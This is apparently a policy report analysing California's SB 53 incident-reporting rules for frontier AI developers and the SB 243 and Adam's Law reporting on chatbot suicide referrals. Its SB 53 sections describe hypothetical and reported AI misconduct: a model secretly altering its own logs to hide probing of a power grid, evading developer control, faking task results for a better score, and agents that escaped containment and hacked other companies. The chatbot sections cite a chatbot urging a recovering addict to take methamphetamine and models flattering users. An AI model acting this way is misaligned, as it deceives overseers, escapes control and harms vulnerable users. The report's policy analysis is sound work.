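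Anthropic is still a frontier developer if even one of its models has passed the threshold, and the word "most" suggests that at least one has. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the LessWrong post, guessed that the company's Mythos and Fable models were above the threshold, that Opus 5.5 probably was too, and that several earlier Opus models were below it. If Nesov is right, SB 53 covers Anthropic's strongest public models. But if Anthropic lost control of a model below the threshold and someone was hurt, SB 53 would not require the company to report it.

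The published figure covers only released models. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes three unreleased ones that also appear in Kaplan's charts. The newest scored 186.3 on Anthropic's internal capabilities index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its strongest public model. Whether Anthropic must send Cal OES summaries about such a model depends on how much computation was used to train it, not on its score.

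Kaplan also thought that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in any single training run. If so, a new company could build some of the world's most capable models without becoming a frontier developer under the law. It would not have to report incidents to Cal OES, and the law's encouragement to report voluntarily would not apply to it either. That would defeat the legislature's stated aim of tracking the most advanced systems.

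The threshold may work better for other companies, whose comparable models may need more operations to train. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than its competitors do, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Laboratories usually keep secret how many operations they use in training, and McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's totals, so Cal OES would have trouble telling from public information whether a particular model was covered.

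### The Department of Technology's review

The legislature expected the definitions to become outdated. It acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose serious catastrophic risks and require another law. SB 53 also requires the California Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year and report to the legislature on any changes it recommends. The first report is due by 1 January 2027. The state's register of agency reports, under *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists the due date but no filed report.

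An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General change by regulation which developers the bill covered. The September 2025 amendments replaced that power with yearly recommendations from the department, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, so any change to coverage now requires a new law.

The department must consider whether a company can tell before training that it will be covered, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A test based on computing power is predictable and simple, since a company plans its training runs in advance and only has to add up the operations, but outsiders have trouble verifying the result, as the mistaken estimates of Anthropic's totals show. The department must also follow any definition in federal law, as long as that definition fits SB 53's purposes.

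A test based on capabilities would avoid some of these problems, and outsiders could check it for released models. But a company can't be sure how capable a model will be until training ends. Another possible measure is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan objected to using loss alone as a limit on development because loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's index, while o3 scored 149. A legal threshold based on loss could therefore cover the weaker model and miss the stronger one.

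On its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the California Department of Technology invited anyone to suggest changes to the three definitions through an online form. It would review only comments received before 1 June 2026. It also told people not to submit confidential information, so a company could not use the form to disclose secret training totals, which would have been some of the most useful evidence.

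Anthropic has publicly proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations for large developers. McCandlish said the company had described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and had recommended 10^25 since June 2026. June 2026 was probably too late for the department's form, unless Anthropic had also submitted the proposal earlier. The December figures missed the deadline, but the department could still consider them because the law requires it to assess recent evidence.

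The lower threshold would probably cover more of Anthropic's own models, as McCandlish acknowledged. Because it would apply only to large developers, it would spare small companies, but it would also not cover a startup with a powerful model and little revenue. SB 53 instructs the department to aim its definition of a large developer at "well-resourced" companies, so the department could recommend counting investment or spending on computing as well as revenue. If algorithms keep improving quickly, capable models may eventually fall below 10^25 operations too.

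In November 2026 the Government Operations Agency, which includes the Department of Technology, published separate recommendations that went further. The state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and expand incident reporting, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). If lawmakers applied the reporting duty to all AI companies, the computing threshold would matter much less. A bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, unless it was an urgency measure.

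## What frontier developers report, and when

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve harm that has already happened, and only the fourth, in which a model deceives its developer, can require a report before anyone is hurt. Large developers also send Cal OES regular summaries of risk from internal use of their models, which can arrive before anything has gone wrong.

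### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Two of the four kinds of incident depend on the term "catastrophic risk". The California Legislature's final text defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will contribute materially to a very large harm. The risk can come from developing, storing or using the model as well as from releasing it, so a model that nobody outside the company has used can still pose one.

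The harm must be the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Property includes intangible property, which probably covers data and trade secrets, but a fall in a company's share price doesn't count. A cyberattack that destroyed $300 million worth of a bank's records and then cut its market value by $5 billion would not meet the threshold.

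The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Because of the rule about human oversight, the definition mainly covers hacking that a model does by itself, even though the legislature's findings list AI-enabled hacking among the dangers behind the law. If a criminal gang used a model to attack a power grid and approved each step, the attack might not qualify however much damage it did, because the gang would be supervising the model. If the gang named a target and left the model to work alone, the attack probably would qualify.

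Evading control is a broader category, because the model doesn't have to commit a crime or help with a weapon. A model that evaded its developer's control and accidentally caused a blackout costing $2 billion would qualify.

All the harm must come from a single incident, a term that SB 53 does not define. Suppose a model working alone attacks 30 hospitals over a month, and two patients die at each. The 60 deaths pass the threshold only if the whole campaign counts as one incident. That reading seems more sensible, and a clause near the end of SB 53 calls for a liberal interpretation. But a developer could cite the removal of "scheme, or course of conduct" in September 2025 to argue that each attack is a separate incident.

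The definition also excludes three kinds of risk. The first is from information that people could find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A model adds little danger by repeating a pathogen's published genome, but if it combines scattered papers into a working recipe, it has probably produced something new. The second is from lawful activity of the federal government, such as the armed forces' use of a model. The third is from harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not contribute materially. If a factory's control software fails and causes an explosion, the developer of a model that only formatted the factory's maintenance records does not have to report the explosion.

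### The four kinds of incident

If someone accesses, steals or tampers with a frontier model's weights without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury, the developer must report it. A single minor injury is enough. For example, the developer would have to report a theft if the thief copied the weights, removed the model's safeguards and used it to disable an ambulance service, and a patient died waiting. The developer would not have to tell the state if the thief only sold the weights to a hostile government.

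It is strange that SB 53 doesn't require the developer to report the theft until someone gets hurt. The developer can't take back a stolen copy, and the state could probably do the most good in the days after the theft, by warning hospitals, utilities and other likely targets. Even after an injury, the developer has to find out that the stolen copy was involved, which the thief has every reason to hide.

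SB 53's whistleblower chapter defines "critical safety incident" more broadly than the law's reporting rules do. Its definition includes thefts that lead only to property damage, and it covers all foundation models, not just frontier models. But the chapter uses the term only to identify the employees it protects, namely those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents. An engineer who works to prevent financially damaging thefts can therefore be protected, even though the company would not have to report such a theft to Cal OES. The mismatch may be a drafting error from the hurried rewrite of September 2025.

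Developers must also report harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The clearest case would be terrorists following a model's expert instructions to release a nerve agent that killed 80 people. A cyberattack that a model carried out alone would not qualify if it cost $900 million and injured nobody.

The law is less clear about disasters that turn out smaller than they might have been. Suppose the nerve agent could have killed hundreds of people, but the wind changed and ten died. Arguably, the risk materialized when the attackers released the agent, so the developer must report any harm that followed. But the law defines the risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, so a developer could reply that it never materialized. If so, the developer might not have to report the ten deaths, since nobody stole the weights and the model did what its users asked. The clause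 on liberal interpretation supports reporting, and few companies would want to defend their silence in public, but clearer wording would help.

A developer must report loss of control of a frontier model if it causes a death or even one bodily injury. For example, if a model running a chemistry laboratory ignored an order to stop and then started a fire that burned a technician, the developer would have to report it. If the fire destroyed the laboratory but hurt nobody, the developer would have to report it only if the damage was large enough to count as a catastrophe.

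SB 53 does not define loss of control or specify whose control matters. A customer might lose control of an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, while the developer could still shut it down. The law's literal wording covers an injury in that case, but the developer might never hear about it.

The rule on deception has the most conditions. It applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. For example, a model that writes software for its developer might secretly alter the logs of its own actions to hide its search for a way into a power grid. The developer would probably have to report this even if the model never accessed the grid.

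An event must meet all of these conditions to be reportable as deception. A model that lies to a customer doesn't qualify, because it hasn't deceived its developer. A model that breaks out of a restricted environment without hiding anything has escaped a control, but not by deception. A model that fakes the result of a programming task to get a better score has deceived its developer, but probably hasn't shown any greater risk of catastrophe.

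The exception for tests covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". For instance, researchers might leave a monitoring system's off switch within a model's reach to see whether the model secretly uses it. If a model deceived its overseers during an ordinary test of its hacking skills, the exception probably would not apply. Exempting tests designed to elicit deception makes sense because developers learn a lot from them and might run fewer if they had to tell the state each time a model behaved deceptively in one.

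Most cases will probably depend on whether the deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". SB 53 provides no way to measure the increase, and the developer is the first to judge it. A developer that decides an episode was harmless files no report, and Cal OES may never learn that the episode happened. An employee who works on these risks and disagrees could go to the Attorney General under the whistleblower protections.

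### The two deadlines

A developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to Cal OES. Suppose someone steals a model's weights in January and uses them in March in an attack that injures several people, but the developer doesn't connect the attack with its model until 1 June. The report is due on 16 June, about five months after the theft. SB 53 does not define discovery, which could mean when an engineer first sees the evidence or when the company's lawyers conclude that the event qualifies.

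SB 53's 24-hour warning about an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury must go to an authority suited to the incident, which can be any law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. For a planned biological attack, that might be the FBI, and for an attack on a town's water supply, the local police. Many summaries of the law wrongly name Cal OES as the recipient. Cal OES might be suitable in some cases, but the law does not single it out. The September 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection comes closer, since it mentions law enforcement, but it omits other public safety agencies, such as fire departments.

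The committee also wrote that developers have 15 days "unless" the threat is imminent, which could suggest that the urgent warning replaces the report to Cal OES. The law is a little ambiguous because it makes the 15-day duty "subject to" the 24-hour rule. But it requires a report to Cal OES on "any" critical safety incident, so a developer should probably give the warning and also file the report.

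A more serious weakness of the 24-hour rule is that it applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident. If a thief steals a model's weights and threatens to use them against a hospital the next day, SB 53 does not require the developer to warn anyone, because nobody has been hurt yet. A responsible company would call the police anyway. The rule helps mainly when an incident has injured some people and is about to injure more, or when a model's deception puts people in immediate danger.

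SB 53 also lets Cal OES designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the state's reporting rules, if it is meant to deal with catastrophic risk and its reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer could then declare that it will follow the federal rules instead, and failing to meet them would violate SB 53. The federal rules wouldn't have to require any report to California, so the state could learn about incidents secondhand.

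### What a report contains

The report can be very short, because SB 53 requires only four items: the date, a plain description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. The law does not specifically require the name of the model, the number of people hurt, the cause, or what the developer has done about it. Cal OES could add such questions, since the law sets only the minimum contents of the form. The reasons are probably the most useful of the four items, because they put the developer's interpretation of the law on record, and Cal OES can compare it with other developers' interpretations.

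A developer that learns more after filing may amend its report but doesn't have to. This is a weak point, since a company is unlikely to fully understand a complicated incident within 15 days. If it reports one injury and later discovers 20 more from the same incident, the reporting section doesn't clearly require it to send a correction.

The law also doesn't address investigations. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that state laws require developers to report incidents without specifying what investigation should follow or what evidence developers must keep. To work out why a model acted as it did, investigators would probably need the logs of its actions and the exact version that was running, but a company may routinely delete or replace both. SB 53's five-year retention requirement covers only the passages developers redact from documents they publish under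 the law.

Reports from the public, which Cal OES also accepts in confidence, could reveal incidents that a developer missed. For example, a hospital might notice before the developer does that an AI system has injured a patient. But an outsider would often struggle to explain why an event qualifies, because that can depend on facts only the developer has, such as whether the model was a frontier model. Cal OES must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's.

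### Summaries of risk from internal use

Developers often use a new model internally before releasing it, for instance to write code or run experiments. Such a model could do a lot of damage even if it never reaches a customer. Large developers send Cal OES summaries of this risk every three months by default, but a developer can set another "reasonable schedule" by giving it to Cal OES in writing. The law does not require Cal OES to approve the schedule.

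A developer must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model, and lending a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment. A company could therefore use a powerful model internally for a year without publishing a transparency report on it. During that time, its summaries to Cal OES might be the only documents under SB 53 that discuss the model specifically.

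How much Cal OES learns depends on the developer. SB 53 requires a developer to summarize "any assessment" of risk from internal use, but it sets no format or minimum length and does not specify which tests an assessment must include. The developer can't ignore this risk, because it must publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses and manages risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. But a vague framework could lead to brief assessments and even less detailed summaries, and SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to demand the full assessment.

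The summaries are confidential, and Cal OES must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. Outside researchers therefore can't check the developer's reasoning. But confidentiality may make the summaries more candid, because a company is more likely to describe a weakness in its own monitoring if competitors and potential attackers won't read about it.

### Criticism of the triggers

The main criticism of SB 53's incident reporting is that it starts too late and covers too little. Newsom's working group favored reporting near misses as well as actual harm, but SB 53 covers near misses only when they involve deception. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state concluded the hack did not meet the reporting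 threshold. Wiener now calls the narrower approach a mistake.

In August 2026, OpenAI said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain the case for starting modestly. They describe an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts too early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. But they note that models have since found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. They expect such incidents to become more frequent and more serious, and conclude that California will need to ensure the government receives enough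 information about them.

Some of the writers are close to the subject. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led Newsom's working group and now works at Anthropic, and Michael Chen has since joined Cal OES. They know the law unusually well but also have some reason to think well of its basic design, which makes their call for more information on incidents more persuasive.

The evidence dilemma was a good argument for a cautious start in 2025, when lawmakers had little experience to draw on, but it is a weaker argument for keeping the current triggers. If the reports are meant to produce evidence, a rule that usually requires them only after an injury produces that evidence late and leaves out near misses that could show how to prevent the injury.

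A better defense is that broader triggers could overwhelm Cal OES with trivial reports. If every loss of control counted, a developer might have to report each time an agent deleted the wrong folder. Injuries are also fairly easy to establish, while engineers could argue for weeks about whether an agent was out of control or had just misunderstood its instructions. According to Ziosi and colleagues, California still has to decide, among other things, how to sort through information about incidents.

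The worry about trivial reports is somewhat reasonable for loss of control, but lawmakers could limit the problem by covering only serious cases, such as a model breaking into another organization's systems. The worry is much less reasonable for stolen weights. Successful thefts of a frontier model's weights are probably rare, each one matters, and the developer can usually recognize one without resolving hard questions about the model's behavior. A rule that covered all such thefts, as Wiener's July 2025 draft did, would probably add very little paperwork.

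Incident reports are only one part of SB 53. Published frameworks and summaries of risk from internal use address danger before anything goes wrong. But these documents cover only the risks a company has thought of, and an incident can reveal others.

### The governor's order and the November recommendations

Newsom responded to the criticism on 18 September 2026, when he signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). It gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws, in consultation with Cal OES and national experts. The agency had to consider expanding the definition of a critical safety incident to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently reported. The order did not mention the reporting deadlines, the theft of weights or the rule on deception.

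The order did not change SB 53, because only the legislature can amend the definition. It asked whether such amendments would be technically feasible and effective. It also covered on-site audits, independent checks of companies' safety documents and a "kill switch" for frontier models. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026) notes that SB 1047 had some similar requirements. The story, first published by CalMatters, attributes Newsom's change of mind since he vetoed that bill to public alarm over agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that had escaped from tests and attacked other companies.

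The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. Its expert advisers were Alondra Nelson, Rob Reich, Gillian Hadfield and Jason Goldman. The Governor of California summarized its proposal on this subject as "Expand safety incident reporting". Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), another CalMatters story, adds that developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Neither account gives new wording for the four kinds of incident.

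Two other recommendations would affect what the state learns. One would extend whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees, who may know about incidents that a company chose not to report. The other would require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, so the state could compare that figure with the developers' summaries of risk from internal use.

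A 48-hour deadline would give Cal OES a much better chance of acting while an incident is still going on. It would also leave developers little time to investigate, so lawmakers should probably accept a brief first report and require later updates. But the definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. If a thief copied a model's weights but had not yet hurt anyone, the developer would have no incident to report, whatever the deadline.

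Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with the legislature to put "full incident reporting" into law. Legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December.

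## What chatbot operators report, and what the number measures

SB 243's yearly count of crisis referrals depends on how many people in crisis turn to chatbots, how well the operator detects suicidal messages, how often it raises false alarms and how it counts its notices. An operator could catch more suicidal users than it did the year before and still report fewer referrals, for example because it raised fewer false alarms.

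### From a user's message to the yearly total

The California Legislature's final text requires an operator to refer a user to a crisis service if the user "expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm", but it does not define these terms. Someone who writes "I want to kill myself" clearly qualifies. The operator's duty is less clear when a user is worried about a suicidal friend, a novelist wants help with a death scene, or someone writes that everyone would be better off without them.

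The operator then has to detect the message. It might run a separate program that scans conversations for signs of danger, or rely on the chatbot itself to respond properly. SB 243 allows either, and both can fail when a user speaks indirectly. An Assembly floor analysis from September 2025 recounts the last conversations of Sewell Setzer, the Florida 14-year-old. He had told a chatbot plainly that he sometimes thought about killing himself. On the night he died, he asked it, "What if I told you I could come home right now?" A program that examined only that message would probably not have flagged it.

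After detecting a suicidal message, the operator must show the user a notice that refers them to a hotline or similar service. SB 243 doesn't specify what the notice should look like, and some chatbots mention hotlines in their ordinary replies. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) includes a sample reply to a frightened user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. Near the end of the reply, ChatGPT mentions that people in the United States can text 988, the national crisis line. If a sentence like that qualifies as a notice, an operator has to search its chatbot's replies to get a full count of notices. This sentence might still be excluded because the user had not mentioned suicide.

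The operator must report the "number of times" it issued a notice, which suggests that ten notices in one conversation count as ten. An operator that showed one notice and kept it on the screen would report one. The referral rule covers "users" without mentioning where they live, so it is also unclear whether to count users outside California. One global company might report its worldwide total and another only its California total. Because the count is per operator, a company with several chatbots can give a single figure for all of them.

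The first reports are due from 1 July 2027 and cover the preceding calendar year, so operators will report a notice shown to a user on 2 January 2026 about 18 months after the user saw it. Operators need records going back to the start of 2026 to produce the first count, although SB 243 does not expressly require them to keep any.

### The two descriptions and the limit on content

Along with the count, an operator must describe its protocols to "detect, remove, and respond to" suicidal ideation by users. The word "remove" fits a social network, which can take down a post, but it is hard to see what an operator would remove from a private conversation.

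The operator must also describe its protocols to prohibit "a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation or actions". Read literally, this would keep a chatbot from discussing suicide at all, even though another section requires the operator to refer suicidal users to help. Lawmakers presumably meant replies that encourage or assist suicide. But an operator could also describe a protocol that has the chatbot change the subject, which might leave a suicidal user feeling more alone.

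These descriptions may be more useful than the count. If an operator explains what its system looks for, when it shows a notice and whether it repeats the notice, readers can at least work out what the operator has counted. But SB 243 doesn't require that much detail. Operators must already publish details of their suicide protocols on their websites, and some will probably send the state the same text.

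SB 243 bans personal information about users from the report, which "shall include only" the count and the two descriptions. The word "only" seems to prevent operators from adding harmless context, such as their number of users or test results for their detection systems. Operators could publish those figures elsewhere, or perhaps include some of them in the description of their protocols.

### Why the total is hard to read

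Suppose that an operator shows at most one notice in each conversation. Let C be the number of conversations in a year and D the number in which a user expresses suicidal thoughts. Let s be the share of those conversations that the system detects, and f the share of all other conversations in which it raises a false alarm. Then:

notices = sD + f(C − D)

The term sD is the number of suicidal conversations the system catches, and f(C − D) is the number of false alarms. The table applies the formula to an imaginary operator with 1,000,000 conversations, 1,500 of them suicidal. All the figures are illustrative.

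| Detection system | Suicidal conversations caught | Suicidal conversations missed | False alarms | Notices reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (s = 0.8, f = 0.001) | 1,200 | 300 | about 1,000 | about 2,200 |
| Improved (s = 0.95, f = 0.0002) | 1,425 | 75 | about 200 | about 1,625 |
| Weakened (s = 0.4, f = 0.001) | 600 | 900 | about 1,000 | about 1,600 |

The operator's count falls by about a quarter if it improves its system to miss 75 suicidal conversations instead of 300, and by almost the same amount if it weakens the system so that it misses 900. Someone who saw only the totals could not tell which had happened.

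False alarms can make up a large share of notices because nearly all conversations have nothing to do with suicide. In the original system, only one ordinary conversation in 1,000 sets off a false alarm, yet almost half the notices go to people who never expressed a suicidal thought. A system that missed every suicidal conversation and wrongly flagged 22 in every 10,000 others would also produce about 2,200 notices.

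OpenAI describes the same difficulty in a footnote to its own figures. It has to accept some false positives to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations, and it compares this to testing for a rare disease. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

An operator might reasonably choose a system that raises many false alarms, because failing to show a hotline number to a suicidal user may do much more harm than showing one unnecessarily to a novelist. A high count can therefore reflect caution. But an operator worried about bad publicity could lower its count by making the system less sensitive, and the report would not reveal the change. Injured users' right to sue gives operators some reason not to do this.

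The total would be easier to interpret if operators also had to report some basic facts that SB 243 leaves out:

- **The number of users or conversations.** A count of 5,000 would be very high for an app with 20,000 users, but low for Character.AI, which has over 20 million by an estimate in the Assembly floor analysis.
- **Repeat notices to the same person.** A thousand notices might mean that a thousand people each had one bad night, or that 50 people were in danger for months.
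- **What happened next.** The user might have called the hotline, closed the app or attempted suicide. Operators often can't know, but they could count how many people tapped a link to a crisis service.
- **Harmful replies.** If a chatbot shows the notice and then encourages the user to die, the operator adds one to its total, just as it would after a kind and sensible reply.

Senator Steve Padilla hoped that the referral figures would show how common the problem was. They can't do that unless readers know roughly how accurate each operator's detection system is. Still, if a company's count tripled in a year without a new detection system, a new method of counting or a surge in users, the office would have good reason to ask why.

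### The rule on evidence-based methods

SB 243 also requires operators to "use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". This is puzzling, because operators must report how many notices they issued, but not any measurement of suicidal ideation.

The rule would fit better in the 2025 drafts, which required operators to count how often they detected suicidal ideation. The Senate Judiciary Committee describes one draft that would have had operators send these counts to the Department of Health Care Services. The rule may be left over from those drafts. However, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doesn't mention it in its detailed July 2025 list of the bill's provisions. Lawmakers may instead have added it in September, when they removed the original counts and the outside audits.

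The rule could still have some effect, since courts generally try not to treat any part of a statute as meaningless. A court might decide that "measuring" includes detecting, so an operator would need evidence that its system works. An operator that relied on an untested list of keywords would then break the law. But SB 243 doesn't specify a method or a minimum accuracy. Clinicians usually measure suicidal thoughts by asking a patient standard questions, and evidence that those questions work doesn't show that a program can detect the same thoughts in a casual conversation about school.

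### How common suicidal conversations are

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent.

The estimate for users probably leaves out many people with suicidal thoughts, because it covers only explicit signs of planning or intent. It is also weekly, and different people go through crises in different weeks, so the share of users who have such a conversation over a year is probably higher. OpenAI warned that both estimates might change materially as it improved its methods, and that future measurements might not be comparable with past ones. An operator's referral counts could also fail to be comparable from year to year, but SB 243 doesn't require operators to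 warn readers about this.

Users may well talk about suicide more often on apps that companies market as companions. The Assembly floor analysis cites MIT Media Lab research in which about 12% of users turned to companion chatbots because they were lonely, and 14% to discuss mental health or personal issues. In a separate survey of 1,000 ChatGPT users, only a few used it as a companion, but those who did reported greater loneliness. These findings don't measure how often users of companion apps talk about suicide, but they suggest that ChatGPT's rate is a poor guide to what a companion app should report.

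OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The groups overlap. SB 243's count covers these problems only when the user also expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, although intense attachment to a chatbot was one of Padilla's main reasons for writing the bill.

### How well chatbots respond to a crisis

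OpenAI published the estimates alongside test results for an updated version of GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. The company had worked with more than 170 clinicians, who wrote ideal answers and rated the chatbot's replies. In OpenAI's automated grading of over 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated model behaved as the company wanted 91% of the time, up from 77% for the version released in August. Clinicians who compared replies to difficult conversations found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the updated model than from GPT-4o, an older model.

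OpenAI deliberately chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, so that it could keep measuring improvements. The 9% failure rate is therefore not the share of suicidal users whom ChatGPT fails. The 91% can't serve as s in the formula either, because the graders judged the whole reply, not just whether the model detected a crisis. A model could recognize the danger, give the hotline number and still fail because the rest of its answer was cold or careless.

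OpenAI estimated that the rate of replies falling short of its standards in real conversations had dropped by 65%, but it did not give the rate itself. The drop could be from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, and the first would leave ten times as many poor replies as the second. OpenAI also did not publish how many suicidal conversations its system misses or how many of its alarms are false, the two figures most needed to interpret a count of referrals.

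The updated model stayed over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations, which is encouraging because OpenAI had acknowledged problems in long conversations before, and people often talk to companion chatbots for hours. But OpenAI wrote the standards, ran the tests and chose which results to publish, and its figures apply only to its own models. A small companion app built on an older model might do much worse.

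The clinicians were trained psychiatrists and psychologists, yet pairs of them agreed on whether a reply was good only 71% to 77% of the time, so operators will probably also disagree about whether some messages should trigger a referral.

Chatbots can also do harm before a user mentions suicide. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites an experiment in which researchers invented a taxi driver named Pedro, who was trying to give up methamphetamine but was tempted to take some to stay awake at work. The chatbot told him to go ahead. In its analysis of a 2026 bill, the committee also cites a Stanford study published in *Science* in March 2026. In that study, AI models endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49% more often than people did, and users trusted the flattering models more. Replies like these could make a vulnerable person's situation worse for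 months without adding to the operator's count of referrals.

### What Adam's Law adds

Adam's Law takes a different approach from SB 243 by regulating how operators design and test chatbots that children use. Most of its duties start on 1 July 2027, the day operators can begin filing referral reports. An operator must either determine each user's age or apply the main protections for children to everyone. Eichen and Leong (2026), two lawyers at the firm ZwillGen, explain in *Adam's Law* that apps will mostly determine age by requesting an age bracket from the phone's operating system or app store. An operator that keeps children out avoids most of the other duties.

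The chaptered text, which GovBuddy reproduces, requires operators that admit children to have a crisis protocol for them. The protocol must include a clear referral to a crisis service and reduce the risk that the chatbot will promote suicide or self-harm. If the operator decides there is a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm, it must also notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's (unless that might put the child in serious danger), give the child a quick way to connect directly to 988 or a similar helpline, or do both.

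If an operator has taken one of these steps, or knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must also notify a parent, if practicable and if it has not already done so, and keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. This is close to an incident report, since the operator has to recognize a particular event and preserve the evidence, but it doesn't have to tell the state about the event. Even if it knew that a child had died after talking to its chatbot, it could send the Office of Suicide Prevention only its usual yearly total.

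Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, the operator must also assess the risks to children, including physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious invasions of privacy and unlawful discrimination. It must summarize its test results, describe its methods and take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it finds. If it used only publicly available tests, it must explain why, which is sensible because companies can tune a chatbot to do well on tests they have already seen. The operator doesn't have to file the assessment with the state or publish it, but it must publish a more general child safety policy.

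Independent auditors will check whether operators comply. A chatbot already on the market must have its first audit by 1 January 2029, another every two years, and an extra one before any major change that increases the risk to children. Operators with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032. The law contains two versions of the audit section, both with the same deadlines and revenue exemption. Which version applies depends on whether another bill, AB 1405, takes effect by January 2027.

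The operator must send the Attorney General a summary of each audit and post a high-level summary on its website. The Attorney General can request the full report "for cause" but must keep it confidential. The final law leaves out three requirements that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described in an earlier version of the bill in July 2026: yearly audits, a yearly public report by the Attorney General and a way for researchers to study anonymized audit data.

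By 1 January 2028, the Attorney General must also set up a way for consumers to submit complaints about companion chatbots. A parent could use it to describe exactly what a chatbot said to their child, which a referral count leaves out. The complaints may not reach the Office of Suicide Prevention, because the law does not require the Attorney General to share them. Operators must separately provide a way for outsiders to report child safety risks directly to the company.

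SB 243's crisis referral and yearly report requirements remain unchanged. TechNet had raised concerns about overlap between the two laws, and some overlap remains. From July 2027, when a child expresses suicidal thoughts, a referral could satisfy both laws, and the operator would include it in its yearly count. The operator would not count a warning to a parent, because it does not refer the user to a crisis service.

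Although the reporting rule is the same, the new protections could change the numbers. By default, children will be limited to one hour of chat at a time and two hours a day, and some operators may exclude children. Either could reduce the number of referrals even if operators detect crises just as well. The 2027 count will be especially hard to compare with other years' counts because most of the new rules start halfway through the year. Operators will also know more about their users' ages, but the limit on what a report can contain seems to prevent them from listing referrals given to children separately.

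### AB 1988 and the crisis pause

In 2026, Assemblymember Gail Pellerin proposed a stronger response for users of any age in AB 1988. The bill would have required operators to look for "credible crisis expressions", meaning statements that reasonably indicate a wish to harm oneself or others, without relying on keywords alone. After the first such statement, the chatbot would have warned the user and given the contact details for 988. After a second within 72 hours, it would have stopped chatting until a human moderator had read the messages and decided what to do.

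According to the bill's findings, in the text on GovBuddy, suicidal crises are often brief, and a pause can interrupt obsessive thoughts and make people less impulsive. Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services sponsored the bill. The state board that licenses therapists also supported it but recommended requiring training for the moderators, according to Helms (2026), in *Legislative Update*.

The pause could also have done harm. The first version of the bill set it at 20 minutes, but the April amendments replaced that limit with human review and gave moderators no deadline. Someone who confided in a chatbot late at night might have waited hours for a reply, with no one else to talk to. Others might have learned to hide their suicidal thoughts to keep the conversation going. A short deadline for review would have reduced the wait, but users would still have had a reason to hide those thoughts.

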